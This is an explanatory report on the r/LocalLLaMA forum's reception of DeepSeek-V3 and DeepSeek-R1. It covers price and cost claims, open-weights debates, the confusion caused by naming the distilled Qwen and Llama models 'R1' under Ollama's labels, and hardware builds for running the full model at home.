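# How r/LocalLLaMA received DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

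## What DeepSeek released and how the forum greeted it

r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Its name comes from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, but members discuss any model they can download. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, gathered its posts from March 2023 to the end of January 2025 and counted 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments after removing bots, deletions and one-word replies. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory, which the developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, describes as an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In less than four weeks, from late December 2024 to late January 2025, it released two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

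Both models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, whether or not the data and training code are public. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and tokens per second measure how fast a model writes. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, and the parameters used for that token are called active parameters. A reasoning model, such as R1, is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. "Full R1" means the 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models, which are existing Qwen (Alibaba) or Llama (Meta) models that it fine-tuned on text generated with R1. Quantization stores parameters with fewer bits each, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. Many hobbyists use Ollama, a program that downloads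 and runs a model with one command. DeepSeek also offers a hosted service, meaning a website, an app and a paid interface (API) that run the model on its own servers.

A thread's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The scores here come from AI News, a daily newsletter that recorded them shortly after posting, so final totals may differ. A language model wrote the newsletter's comment summaries (AI News (2024) credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its recaps) and made mistakes. For example, AI News' *PRIME* (2025) expanded "17 tps" in a thread title to 17 transactions per second instead of 17 tokens per second. Titles and numbers are good evidence of what drew attention, but the paraphrased comments are weaker evidence because they rarely show how many people held a view.

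### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek put V3's weights online on 25 December 2024 with no announcement and no model card, the page that usually documents a model. Outsiders had 688 gigabytes of files and one early result, a preview's score of 48.4 percent on the coding leaderboard Aider Polyglot. Willison noted that only OpenAI's o1 had scored higher. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), followed a day later. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. A router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert handles every token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which it described as high-quality and diverse. Willison (2024) remarked in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that it documented them no further.

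DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips (a cut-down H100 with slower links between chips) at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is a rental equivalent, it also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the 2,048 chips. Post-training trained V3 on reasoning patterns from a model in the R1 series, and the cost breakdown has no line for training that model. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what repeating the final run would cost someone who already knew how to do it. Developing V3 cost more, but DeepSeek did not publish how much.

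Forum members made their own comparisons, mostly of prices. In one early thread, a poster announced that V3 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at API rates 53 times lower (score 291, 113 comments). That multiple used V3's promotional price of $0.28 per million output tokens, against $15 for Sonnet. The promotion ran until 8 February 2025, after which V3 cost $1.10 and the ratio fell to about 14. In a larger thread, covered in AI News' *not much happened today* (2024), the poster used the later prices and asked in the title whether DeepSeek was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o "on most benchmarks at 10% of the price?" (785, 203). The price claim is roughly right, since V3 would cost about 11 percent as much as GPT-4o for both input ($0.27 against $2.50 per million tokens) and output ($1.10 against $10). The quality claim goes a little further than DeepSeek did, since the company claimed only comparable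 performance and conceded that V3 trailed GPT-4o on factual knowledge in English. According to the machine-written summary in AI News, commenters were divided. Some liked V3 for coding, others reported hallucinations, and several worried about terms of service that implied data storage in Beijing.

Another thread put the training budget at 8 to 11 times below normal (518, 58). Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model, provides a basis for both figures. Meta trained it on about 16,000 H100s, roughly eight times as many chips as DeepSeek used, and for 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times DeepSeek's total. This comparison is reasonable because both models' figures are for the final training run. Some commenters elsewhere compared V3's training cost with the $1.6 million they believed OpenAI had spent on a single evaluation of its o3 model, which is a worse comparison because training and evaluation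 are different kinds of expense.

The biggest thread of that week was about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had posted on Twitter that copying an existing idea is simple next to the risk of real innovation. A member shared the post under the title "Sam Altman is taking veiled shots at DeepSeek and Qwen. He mad." AI News' *not much happened today* (2024) of 31 December, a second issue with that title, recorded a score of 1,486 and 432 comments for the thread. The member had inferred that Altman meant DeepSeek, and a month later people on another subreddit were still asking whether he had. The replies accused OpenAI of doing the same thing. They said it had built on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published, had scraped the internet for training data without paying, and now kept its own findings to itself. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it doesn't refute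 Altman's narrower point that following is easier than going first.

Criticism of V3 drew fewer votes but was often more specific. One member ran it through Misguided Attention, a set of familiar puzzles altered so that a model that has memorized the original answers will tend to get them wrong. V3 solved 22 percent of 13 prompts (176, 49), and the poster also reported repetitive loops. The poster blamed overfitting and guessed at several causes, among them V3's compressed memory of earlier text, the mixture-of-experts design and fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The test can't show which of these was responsible. The sample is also very small, with each prompt worth almost eight points, and 22 percent of 13 is not a whole number, so the score presumably averages repeated runs or gives partial credit. The replies largely accepted that V3 stumbled on altered problems. Some suggested testing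 its reasoning with DeepThink, a mode on DeepSeek's website, but that would test a feature of the hosted service rather than the downloadable weights. The result is best taken as a warning that V3's benchmark scores might overstate how well it handles slightly unfamiliar questions.

DeepSeek released V3 under its own license, which commenters on the official release thread (372, 96) called highly restrictive for commercial use. DeepSeek said the license permitted commercial use, so the dispute was over the conditions attached.

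A broader complaint was that open weights are not open source. It came up in a thread about whether V3 was the best open source model (284, 99) and in another where a member declared that an open source model had finally beaten GPT-4 (204, 106). In the second thread, commenters pointed out that V3 relied on R1-Lite, an earlier reasoning model that nobody outside DeepSeek could download.

Lee and colleagues studied how members argue about openness in general and describe three positions. Some members want everything needed to rebuild a model, including the data and training code as well as the weights. V3 doesn't meet that standard, because its 14.8 trillion undocumented training tokens cannot be collected again. Others read traditional software licenses literally and treat weights as something users supply themselves, like the artwork in a game, so they consider open code for running a model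 enough. The pragmatists judge a release by what it lets them do. One of them called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. The pragmatic view naturally appeals to a forum of people who run and adapt models, but it gives up the ability to check what went into the training.

By early January, some of the praise came from people who used V3 daily. A thread titled "DeepSeek V3 is the shit." (524, 207) recommended it to professionals tired of less reliable models. Replies in AI News complained of slow responses to long inputs and trouble with the API, and noted that running V3 yourself required a cluster of server GPUs.

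### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, this time under the MIT license, a short standard license that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work. The complaint about custom terms did not apply to R1.

R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took V3's base model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer and the use of tags around the reasoning. Each attempt then received an advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

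A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its chains of reasoning grew longer and it began checking its work and backtracking, because attempts that did this were more often correct. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This first model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the researchers added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, a reward for sticking to one language, and further training on writing and general helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 percent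 for o1.

R1 displayed its reasoning in full, and DeepSeek explicitly allowed people to train on it, while OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and restricted the use of its outputs to train other models. This mattered to the forum for practical reasons, since a hobbyist could collect R1's worked solutions and use them to teach a small model, as DeepSeek had done to make its six distilled ones. A commenter in AI News' *TinyZero* (2025) singled out this difference from OpenAI. On Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, teknium opened a discussion titled *Thank you deepseek* whose whole text was "that is all". The longest reply listed reasons to thank DeepSeek, including the permission to distill.

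The six smaller models, which later caused much confusion over what counted as R1, were the most popular part of the release. AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) lists the thread on their upload with a score of 790 and 226 comments. Commenters liked that DeepSeek had improved its competitors' models and given them away. The thread "o1 performance at ~1/50th the cost.. and Open Source!!" was close behind, with a score of 668 and 237 comments. A smaller thread, with a score of 155 and 37 comments, compared output prices of $2.19 and $60 per million tokens and called the gap "Insane". The full price list explains the 1/50th figure.

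| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the service has already stored | $0.14 | $7.50 | about 54 |
| New input | $0.55 | $15.00 | about 27 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | about 27 |

Only stored input, meaning text the service has already processed and kept, is fifty times cheaper. Output is 27 times cheaper, and it is likely to make up most of the bill for a reasoning model because the user pays for the whole chain of thought.

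Even that assumes the two models write equally long chains of reasoning. A member tried to correct for length in a thread that AI News' *Project Stargate* (2025) recorded (58, 17). The member estimated that R1 produced 6.22 times as many reasoning tokens as o1, which reduces a 27-fold price advantage to 4.4. Commenters objected that the estimate converted characters into tokens and depended on examples that OpenAI had chosen to publish. One of them had run both models and found R1's reasoning only about 44 percent longer, with a real cost difference of 21.7 times. The second figure deserves more weight because it comes from measured usage, though it reflects one person's mix of tasks. Another member's long comparison of the two models (497, 167) also put R1 at a twentieth of the cost, slightly behind o1 in reasoning and mathematics and ahead of it in creative writing. The best summary the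 forum produced that week is probably that R1 was about twenty times cheaper for nearly the same quality. The thread with a fifty in its title got more than eleven times as many votes as the thread that corrected for length.

Users kept arguing over the word "open" after the move to the MIT license. In the 1/50th thread, some asked where the training code and datasets were, while others argued about political censorship. The purists' objection to V3 applies equally to R1. But the new license settled what people could legally do with the weights, which was the part most members could act on. Commenters in a thread about the license change (349, 105) largely approved.

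Members also wondered how long DeepSeek would keep its releases open. A thread on an interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive (124, 27), summarized his aims as putting basic research ahead of quick commercial returns, with a commitment to open releases. This reminded some commenters of OpenAI's early days. They meant the comparison partly as praise, but also thought DeepSeek might become closed in the same way.

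A week after its release, R1 was known well beyond hobbyists. DeepSeek's app reached first place among free apps in the US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent as investors asked whether AI would need so many chips. AI News' *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025) lists the forum's App Store thread with a score of 1,618 and 341 comments, more than any of the release threads. The app was a slightly odd thing for this forum to celebrate, since it sends every prompt to DeepSeek's servers and many members run models at home to avoid that. The comments were less enthusiastic than the votes. People complained about overloaded servers, doubted that the app offered ordinary users much that ChatGPT did not, and predicted that it would meet the same national security objections as TikTok.

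The same issue included a thread titled "How exactly is Deepseek so cheap?" (386, 334). It drew nearly one comment per point, compared with about one for every five points in the App Store thread, which suggests disagreement. Some commenters credited engineering: the mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic in training, and a technique for predicting several tokens at once. Others suspected that the state subsidized DeepSeek, that the company was selling at a loss to win customers, or that OpenAI and Anthropic simply charged too much. The published papers support the engineering explanation, but they don't show what DeepSeek pays to serve a million tokens, so commenters could not settle whether its prices covered its costs.

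On 31 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. Fortune used the remark in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). In the fuller quotation in Willison (2025), Altman spoke only for himself, said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and added that a new open source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

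### After R1

DeepSeek has kept releasing weights, so the commenters who expected it to stop have been wrong so far, but its models no longer lead the open field as R1 did. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) dates V3-0324, an update to the V3 design, to March 2025 and a theorem-proving model based on the same design to May. V3.2 followed in December. V4 arrived in April 2026 with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, again under the MIT license, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, judged it almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price. Latent.Space's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6T-A49B) and Flash (284B-A13B), Base and Instruct* (2026), an issue of AI News under its new publisher, called DeepSeek "no longer the benchmarks leader" and ranked Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, first among open models. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rated the benchmark results as competitive but short of the best, and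 considered the efficient handling of very long inputs more important. These views come from bloggers and platforms and are only a rough guide to the forum's own. A cooler reception there would fit what Lee and colleagues report from earlier research, that users of open models move on whenever a newer one beats the last. The August 2026 update to V4 Pro appeared first as a paid service, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could not at first confirm that the weights would follow, though they soon did. By October, when V4.1 Flash came out, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, were reporting a US order that restricts both the company and its models in federal civilian procurement. It was not yet clear whether the order covers models that other developers trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

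## The confusion between R1 and the distilled Qwen and Llama models

Full R1 was too large for almost every forum member's computer, but nearly anyone could run at least one of the six distilled models that DeepSeek released with it. People soon called these models R1 too. By the end of January, a post complaining about this had a higher score than the thread where members had welcomed the models about a week earlier.

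### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

Four of the distilled models start from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (written 1.5B, 7B and so on). The 1.5B and 7B models use Qwen2.5-Math, a version Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Two more start from Meta's Llama, the 8B model from Llama 3.1 and the 70B model from Llama 3.3.

To produce the training text, Guo and colleagues had an intermediate version of R1, saved after its first round of reinforcement learning, write several answers to each of a large set of problems. They kept only the correct answers, checking them with fixed rules where possible and otherwise having V3 compare them with a reference solution. They also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation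 and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself), partly reusing V3's training data. The self-cognition samples probably taught the distilled models to introduce themselves as DeepSeek's, which would have added to the confusion.

DeepSeek then ran supervised fine-tuning on each base model, using all 800,000 samples two or three times. At each step the model predicts the next token of a sample, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual token more likely. The model learns to imitate worked solutions and is not rewarded for solving problems itself. DeepSeek trained the full R1 on the same samples but followed this with another round of reinforcement learning. It skipped that round for the distilled models and left it to other researchers, although it thought this could improve the models substantially.

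A distilled model learns from R1 to write out a long chain of reasoning, check it and backtrack before answering. It keeps its base model's architecture and size, and most of its knowledge. The 800,000 samples add little to what the base has already learned, because they contain about 4.3 billion tokens, while pre-training uses trillions (14.8 trillion for V3). The Qwen and Llama bases are also dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The 70B model therefore uses more parameters per token than full R1, which has 37 billion active, but it has only about a tenth as many in total for storing knowledge.

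### What the benchmarks showed

Guo and colleagues tested the distilled models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They also trained a 32B Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, to see whether it could match the distilled version without training on R1's outputs. Each score is the average percentage of correct answers over repeated attempts at each question.

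| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The reinforcement learning run took more than 10,000 steps and produced a model that performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model. The distilled model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on the AIME. A small model apparently gains more from training on a strong model's outputs than from its own reinforcement learning, and needs much less computing power. That comparison excludes the computing power used to train R1, which the distilled model depended on. Guo and colleagues added that going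 beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

The distilled 32B model also beat GPT-4o in all four columns. According to DeepSeek's model card, it beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on the same four tests, though o1-mini had the higher rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces (1,820 against 1,691). A forum thread that called the 32B model "straight SOTA", or state of the art (247, 85), therefore had decent support, at least for mathematics, science and code.

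The 1.5B model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on the AIME and 9 on MATH-500, but trailed it by 16 points on both GPQA's science questions and LiveCodeBench. Its GPQA score of 33.8 percent was not far above the 25 percent or so that random guessing earns on four-choice questions. Some readers still took the math results as a sign of general ability. In *Official DeepSeek R1 Now on Ollama* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a user wrote, without mentioning mathematics, that the 1.5B and 7B models were "outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and would run on a MacBook.

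Competition mathematics suits a small reasoning model unusually well. An AIME problem has one whole-number answer, requires little outside knowledge and rewards long, careful working. GPT-4o did much less working, averaging 711 tokens on one set of competition problems, roughly a tenth of R1's output. The 1.5B model also started out as a mathematics model, and mathematics and code made up about three quarters of the fine-tuning samples and 92 percent of their tokens. None of this would let a 1.5B model hold as many facts as a much larger one.

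Forum members raised the problem on release day. AI News recorded doubts about the 1.5B scores in a thread of color-coded benchmark results (288, 61), along with questions about how the small models would do on MMLU and DROP, which test general knowledge and reading comprehension. DeepSeek had published such scores for full R1 but not for the distilled models. Other commenters were concerned that the distilled models had no reinforcement learning. Some replied that the pipeline included two rounds of it, but those rounds were part of full R1's training, so even people who had looked into the training were confusing the models.

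### Ollama's labels and the complaints

An Ollama label has a name, a colon and usually a size. For most models, the size selects a version within one family. In Ollama's README, for example, gemma3:1b and gemma3:12b are both versions of Google's Gemma 3. Ollama used the same format for R1 and the distilled models, although these models have three different architectures.

Suppose that someone heard in late January 2025 that R1 rivaled o1 and wanted to try it. On Ollama's *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16* page, the available labels worked as follows:

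- deepseek-r1:8b gave them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 that scored 50.4 percent on the AIME.
- deepseek-r1:70b gave them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 that scored 70.0 percent.
- deepseek-r1:671b gave them full R1, which scored 79.8 percent in DeepSeek's own tests. Ollama's standard download was a quantized version of 404 gigabytes.

The labels look like three sizes of one model. In the Hacker News discussion, the owner of a high-end gaming card asked what size of R1 would run on it, and another user explained that only the distilled models would be practical.

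The first big complaint on r/LocalLLaMA came on 23 or 24 January, under the title "Ollama is confusing people by pretending that the little distillation models are 'R1'". AI News recorded a score of 574, with 141 comments. The poster was mainly concerned about DeepSeek's reputation. People were trying the 1.5B model, getting poor answers and blaming R1, and influencers who claimed to run R1 on a phone were running a fine-tuned Qwen. One commenter suggested putting the base model first in the name, as in "Qwen-1.5B-DeepSeek-R1-Trained".

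The second was "PSA: your 7B/14B/32B/70B 'R1' is NOT DeepSeek", which AI News recorded on 28–29 January with a score of 1,246 and 357 comments. Its author was tired of explaining this repeatedly. Commenters blamed labels such as "DeepSeek-R1:70b" and YouTube and TikTok videos whose makers claimed to run DeepSeek at home. People made the same complaint outside the forum, for instance in *How to run DeepSeek R1 locally*, another Hacker News discussion. The mix-up later confused tests of political censorship in R1.

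The PSA's title goes too far in one respect. The smaller models aren't R1, but they are DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek chose the bases, produced the training text and published the results. Some commenters also objected to the word "distillation", saying this was only fine-tuning on R1's answers. They had a point under the narrower technical meaning, in which the small model learns to match the probabilities that the large one assigns to every possible next token. DeepSeek's small models were trained only on finished text. But people in the field use the word for both methods, and a more accurate name for the method would not have helped users identify which model they had downloaded.

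DeepSeek shared the blame with Ollama. It put "DeepSeek-R1" at the front of all six distilled models' names and the base model at the end, so anyone who shortened a name was likely to drop the part that distinguished the model from R1. On release day AI News counted eight "R1 models" and called the term ambiguous. Ollama's page did give each distilled model's full name directly above its command, and the summary at the top mentioned "six dense models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama and Qwen". But people who copied a command from a video or a friend, without reading the page, didn't see this information.

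Ollama added to the confusion by releasing the distilled models before the full R1. The full model was still unavailable when the Hacker News discussion of the release began, and a user objected that the discussion's title was wrong. An Ollama maintainer, mchiang, apologized and explained that the full model had needed extra time for validation. It became available during the discussion. The same user also called the naming confusing, and mchiang asked whether this meant the tags or the names of the distilled models, but got no reply there.

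A machine-written recap in AI News got the relationship between R1 and Qwen backwards. A forum user had posted that "DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B Distill)" was free on HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat site (364, 106). The user named the base model, but the recap described R1 as "a distillation of Qwen 32B".

Calling the distilled models just Qwen or Llama would also be misleading. One user who mostly ran the 70B version said it gave better results than the original Llama but answered more slowly, and found the written-out reasoning useful in itself for brainstorming. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the benchmarks, which clearly show that fine-tuning changed what the models could do.

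### The license question

DeepSeek released the distilled models, like R1, under the MIT license. On release day, Willison found this odd for the two Llama models and doubted that it was compatible with Meta's license. He was less worried about the Qwen models, whose Apache 2.0 license is permissive. On its model page, Ollama repeated DeepSeek's statement that the weights are under MIT and noted that the 8B and 70B bases were originally under the Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licenses. It did not explain how the MIT and Llama terms apply together.

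Meta's terms also require developers who build on Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of the new model's name, according to a clause that a commenter quoted in a Hacker News thread posted by naomiclarkson. DeepSeek seems not to have followed the clause, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has "Llama" near the end. Anyone using the two Llama models commercially would be wise to assume that Meta's terms still apply. A name that began with "Llama" would also have prevented much of the confusion.

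### The labels since May 2025

In late May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 to R1-0528 and released one new distilled model with it, based on the 8B version of Alibaba's newer Qwen 3. Ollama put both under its existing labels. Willison pointed out on 31 May that users who downloaded deepseek-r1:8b a week earlier had got a Llama model, while those who downloaded it now got one with "a completely different base model".

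| Ollama label | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1 (no size) | Distilled Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | R1-0528 distilled Qwen 3 8B |
| deepseek-r1:8b | Distilled Llama 3.1 8B | R1-0528 distilled Qwen 3 8B |
| deepseek-r1:70b | Distilled Llama 3.3 70B | No change |
| deepseek-r1:671b | Full R1 | Full R1-0528 |

The change in May was arguably worse than the original problem. In January a careful user could look up what a label meant, but after May the answer also depended on the download date. Ollama told people with the older version to download the model again if they wanted the new one, so two computers could have different models under the same label. Test results that identify the model only as "deepseek-r1:8b" are therefore hard to interpret.

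Willison recommended a longer tag that specified the release, base model and quantization. He then found that he had downloaded a larger file than the one the short label pointed to, and added a correction calling the mix-up "a great illustration of how confusing these names are". Ollama's tag format could already include the base model's name, as the longer tags did.

Ollama has kept the short labels. Its later model page describes the May change as a "minor version upgrade" to the 8B distilled model, and the other five distilled sizes still have their January labels. The page for the 8B label lists the architecture as qwen3, but the license note on both pages still describes an 8B model derived from Llama 3.1, which is no longer the model under that label.

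Critics of Ollama were still bringing up the episode in 2026. Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a long and openly one-sided essay, accuses the company of removing a distinction that DeepSeek and Hugging Face had kept. Ollama received two requests on GitHub to separate the models and closed both as duplicates, without a fix. The essay attributes the naming to a desire for more downloads, but it offers no evidence, and a wish for short commands would explain the labels equally well. The complaint about Ollama's inaction is stronger, because by then the company had known about the confusion for a year. The essay also describes how people on r/LocalLLaMA repeatedly try a new model through Ollama, get bad results from a faulty template or a bug in the program, and blame the model.

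## The argument over hardware for the full model

Anyone who wanted to run the full R1 instead of a distilled model needed several hundred gigabytes of memory, while a gaming card like Nvidia's RTX 3090 has 24. V3 is the same size as R1, so forum members had been working on the problem since V3's release in December. They disagreed about the cheapest solution and whether the result was useful.

### Memory and speed

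The memory a model needs is roughly

memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The model's 671 billion parameters would take up 1,342 GB at 16 bits each, 671 GB at 8 bits and 336 GB at 4 bits. Actual 4-bit files are larger, at 352 to 404 GB, because the formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some layers at higher precision. The machine also needs memory for the context, which consists of the prompt and the output so far.

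Commenters often left out the number of bits per weight, which is probably why their memory estimates differed so much. AI News recorded 336 GB for V3, which is the 4-bit figure. Another commenter called for ten H100s, whose 800 GB would hold the 8-bit version. After R1 came out, AI News reported an estimate of 1.8 TB, and commenters on the "PSA" thread said the full model needed over 1 TB of GPU memory and was not feasible at home. Those last two figures make sense only at 16 bits. DeepSeek released the weights in 8-bit form, so a 16-bit copy takes twice the space and contains no extra information.

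Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read its memory. To write a token, it has to fetch every active parameter, and on a home machine this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The ceiling is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters

R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so at 8 bits per parameter, generating a token requires reading 37 GB of weights instead of 671 GB. This is why a mixture-of-experts model can run acceptably on ordinary processors.

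On 28 January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, posted a parts list for a $6,000 machine that could run full R1 at 8 bits. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* quotes his description of the machine, which had two AMD EPYC server processors, 24 memory modules of 32 GB each (768 GB in total, costing about $3,400) and no GPU. Carrigan reported 6 to 8 tokens per second, slightly less in long chats. He estimated that enough GPU memory for the same 8-bit model would cost over $100,000. A thread about the build soon appeared on r/LocalLLaMA.

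The 24 modules matter because each has its own channel to a processor. Carrigan's speed depended on the memory a buyer chose, but *High-Bandwidth AMD Server Build for Local LLM Inference*, a 2026 guide to a nearly identical machine, uses DDR5-4800. Each channel then moves 8 bytes 4,800 million times a second:

- One channel: 8 × 4.8 billion = 38.4 GB per second
- All 24 channels: about 922 GB per second
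- Ceiling for R1 at 8 bits: 922 / 37 = about 25 tokens per second

Carrigan's machine reached only a quarter to a third of that. One reason is that each processor connects directly to half of the memory and reaches the rest through a slower link to the other processor. If the software doesn't account for where the parameters are stored, much of the traffic crosses that link. The 2026 guide reports that good placement can double the speed, and gives a result of about 10 tokens per second with an empty context. Miron (2025), in *Way to run DeepSeek's 671B AI model without expensive GPUs discovered*, attributes a similar doubling to a setting in Carrigan's instructions that makes the two halves of memory appear as a single pool.

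The link between processors can't be the whole explanation, though, because a single-processor machine also reached only about a third of its theoretical speed. AI News' *not much happened to end the year* (2024) recorded a thread (175, 51) in which V3 ran at 7 to 9 tokens per second on one EPYC 9374F with 384 GB of memory. That processor has 12 memory channels, and the 4-bit file was 377 GB, so the ceiling was about 22 tokens per second if the memory was DDR5-4800. The machine's software was unfinished, and memory rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth.

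Six to eight tokens per second is about as fast as many people read, but a reasoning model generates a lot of text before its answer. R1 averaged around 7,000 tokens on the competition problems mentioned earlier, which would take Carrigan's machine 15 to 19 minutes. An easier question needing 3,000 tokens would take 6 to 8 minutes. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* reports about 1.4 tokens per second for a 16-bit version on a newer dual-EPYC server with default settings. The reviewer thought that speed acceptable for someone who sets a task and walks away for a few minutes, but a 7,000-token answer would take nearly an hour and a half.

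A long prompt delays the first word of the answer. The machine can process many prompt tokens in one pass, using each parameter it fetches for several of them, so its speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. GPUs do this arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors, and the 2026 guide suggests adding one for this purpose even though the parameters stay in main memory. At 30 prompt tokens per second, for example, a 10,000-token file would delay the answer by more than five minutes.

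### Cheaper and faster alternatives

Carrigan's idea had precedents. A month earlier, a commenter on V3 had expected about 10 tokens per second from a dual EPYC system with 512 GB. *Miqumaxx box*, an older guide, lists the same motherboard, processors and memory as the 2026 guide. Its author joked that a model needing more than 192 GB might one day justify the purchase, but did not expect one soon.

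Other suggestions in the V3 threads were rougher. One was a basic setup with 384 GB of RAM for about $10,000. Another recap in AI News listed 384 GB of RAM and four RTX 3090s as the requirement for one-bit quantization, which is hard to believe because one bit per parameter comes to only 84 GB. The commenters may have meant two separate options, either 384 GB of RAM for a 4-bit model or four 3090s, with 96 GB in total, for a one-bit model. A third proposal, in AI News, was a cluster of eight Mac Minis for about $20,000, with no speed given. Willison (2025), in *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, linked to instructions for connecting several Macs and priced three 192 GB Mac Studios at $16,797.

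The cheapest complete build used old server parts. Digital Spaceport's guide describes a server for about $2,000 with a 64-core EPYC 7702 and 512 GB of DDR4. The memory cost $400, less than a fifth as much per gigabyte as Carrigan's. The server ran R1, quantized to 4 bits, at 3.5 to 4.25 tokens per second. Its eight channels of slow memory gave it a theoretical maximum of about 7 tokens per second, so it used more than half of its bandwidth, a larger share than either of the newer machines did. A context of 16,000 tokens fit, but Digital Spaceport thought the full length would need about 2 TB of memory. The guide also calls the distilled models "vastly inferior", which is harsher than the 32B model's benchmark results justify.

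Another approach was to shrink the model further. Unsloth, a company that makes software for training and running models, released versions of R1 from 131 to 212 GB. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*, explain that reducing every layer to 1.58 bits made the model repeat itself endlessly. They therefore reduced only the experts this far, which hold about 88 percent of the parameters, and kept the more sensitive parts at 4 bits or more. Within each expert, two matrices produce intermediate values and a third scales the result back down:

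output = [f(X · W_gate) × (X · W_up)] · W_down

Multiplying the two intermediate results can produce large numbers, so errors in W_down affect the output more. The Hans used extra bits for the W_down matrices in the first few expert layers.

They tested the result by asking for a Flappy Bird game in three attempts and scoring the code on ten criteria:

| Uneven quantization | Score out of 10 | Uniform quantization | Score out of 10 |
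|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The 131 GB version beat a uniformly quantized version that was a third larger, so where the bits go matters as well as how many there are. But the test was a single programming task, and the people who made the quantized versions did the scoring. The table has no score for unquantized R1, so it doesn't show how much quality was lost to quantization. The smallest version produced a wrong token about once in every 8,000, or close to once per long reasoning answer, so the Hans recommended a sampling setting that rules out very unlikely tokens.

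On two H100s, the smallest version generated 14 tokens per second for a single user and 140 in total across many simultaneous users. A summary in AI News repeated only the 140 figure, which someone running the model alone would not get.

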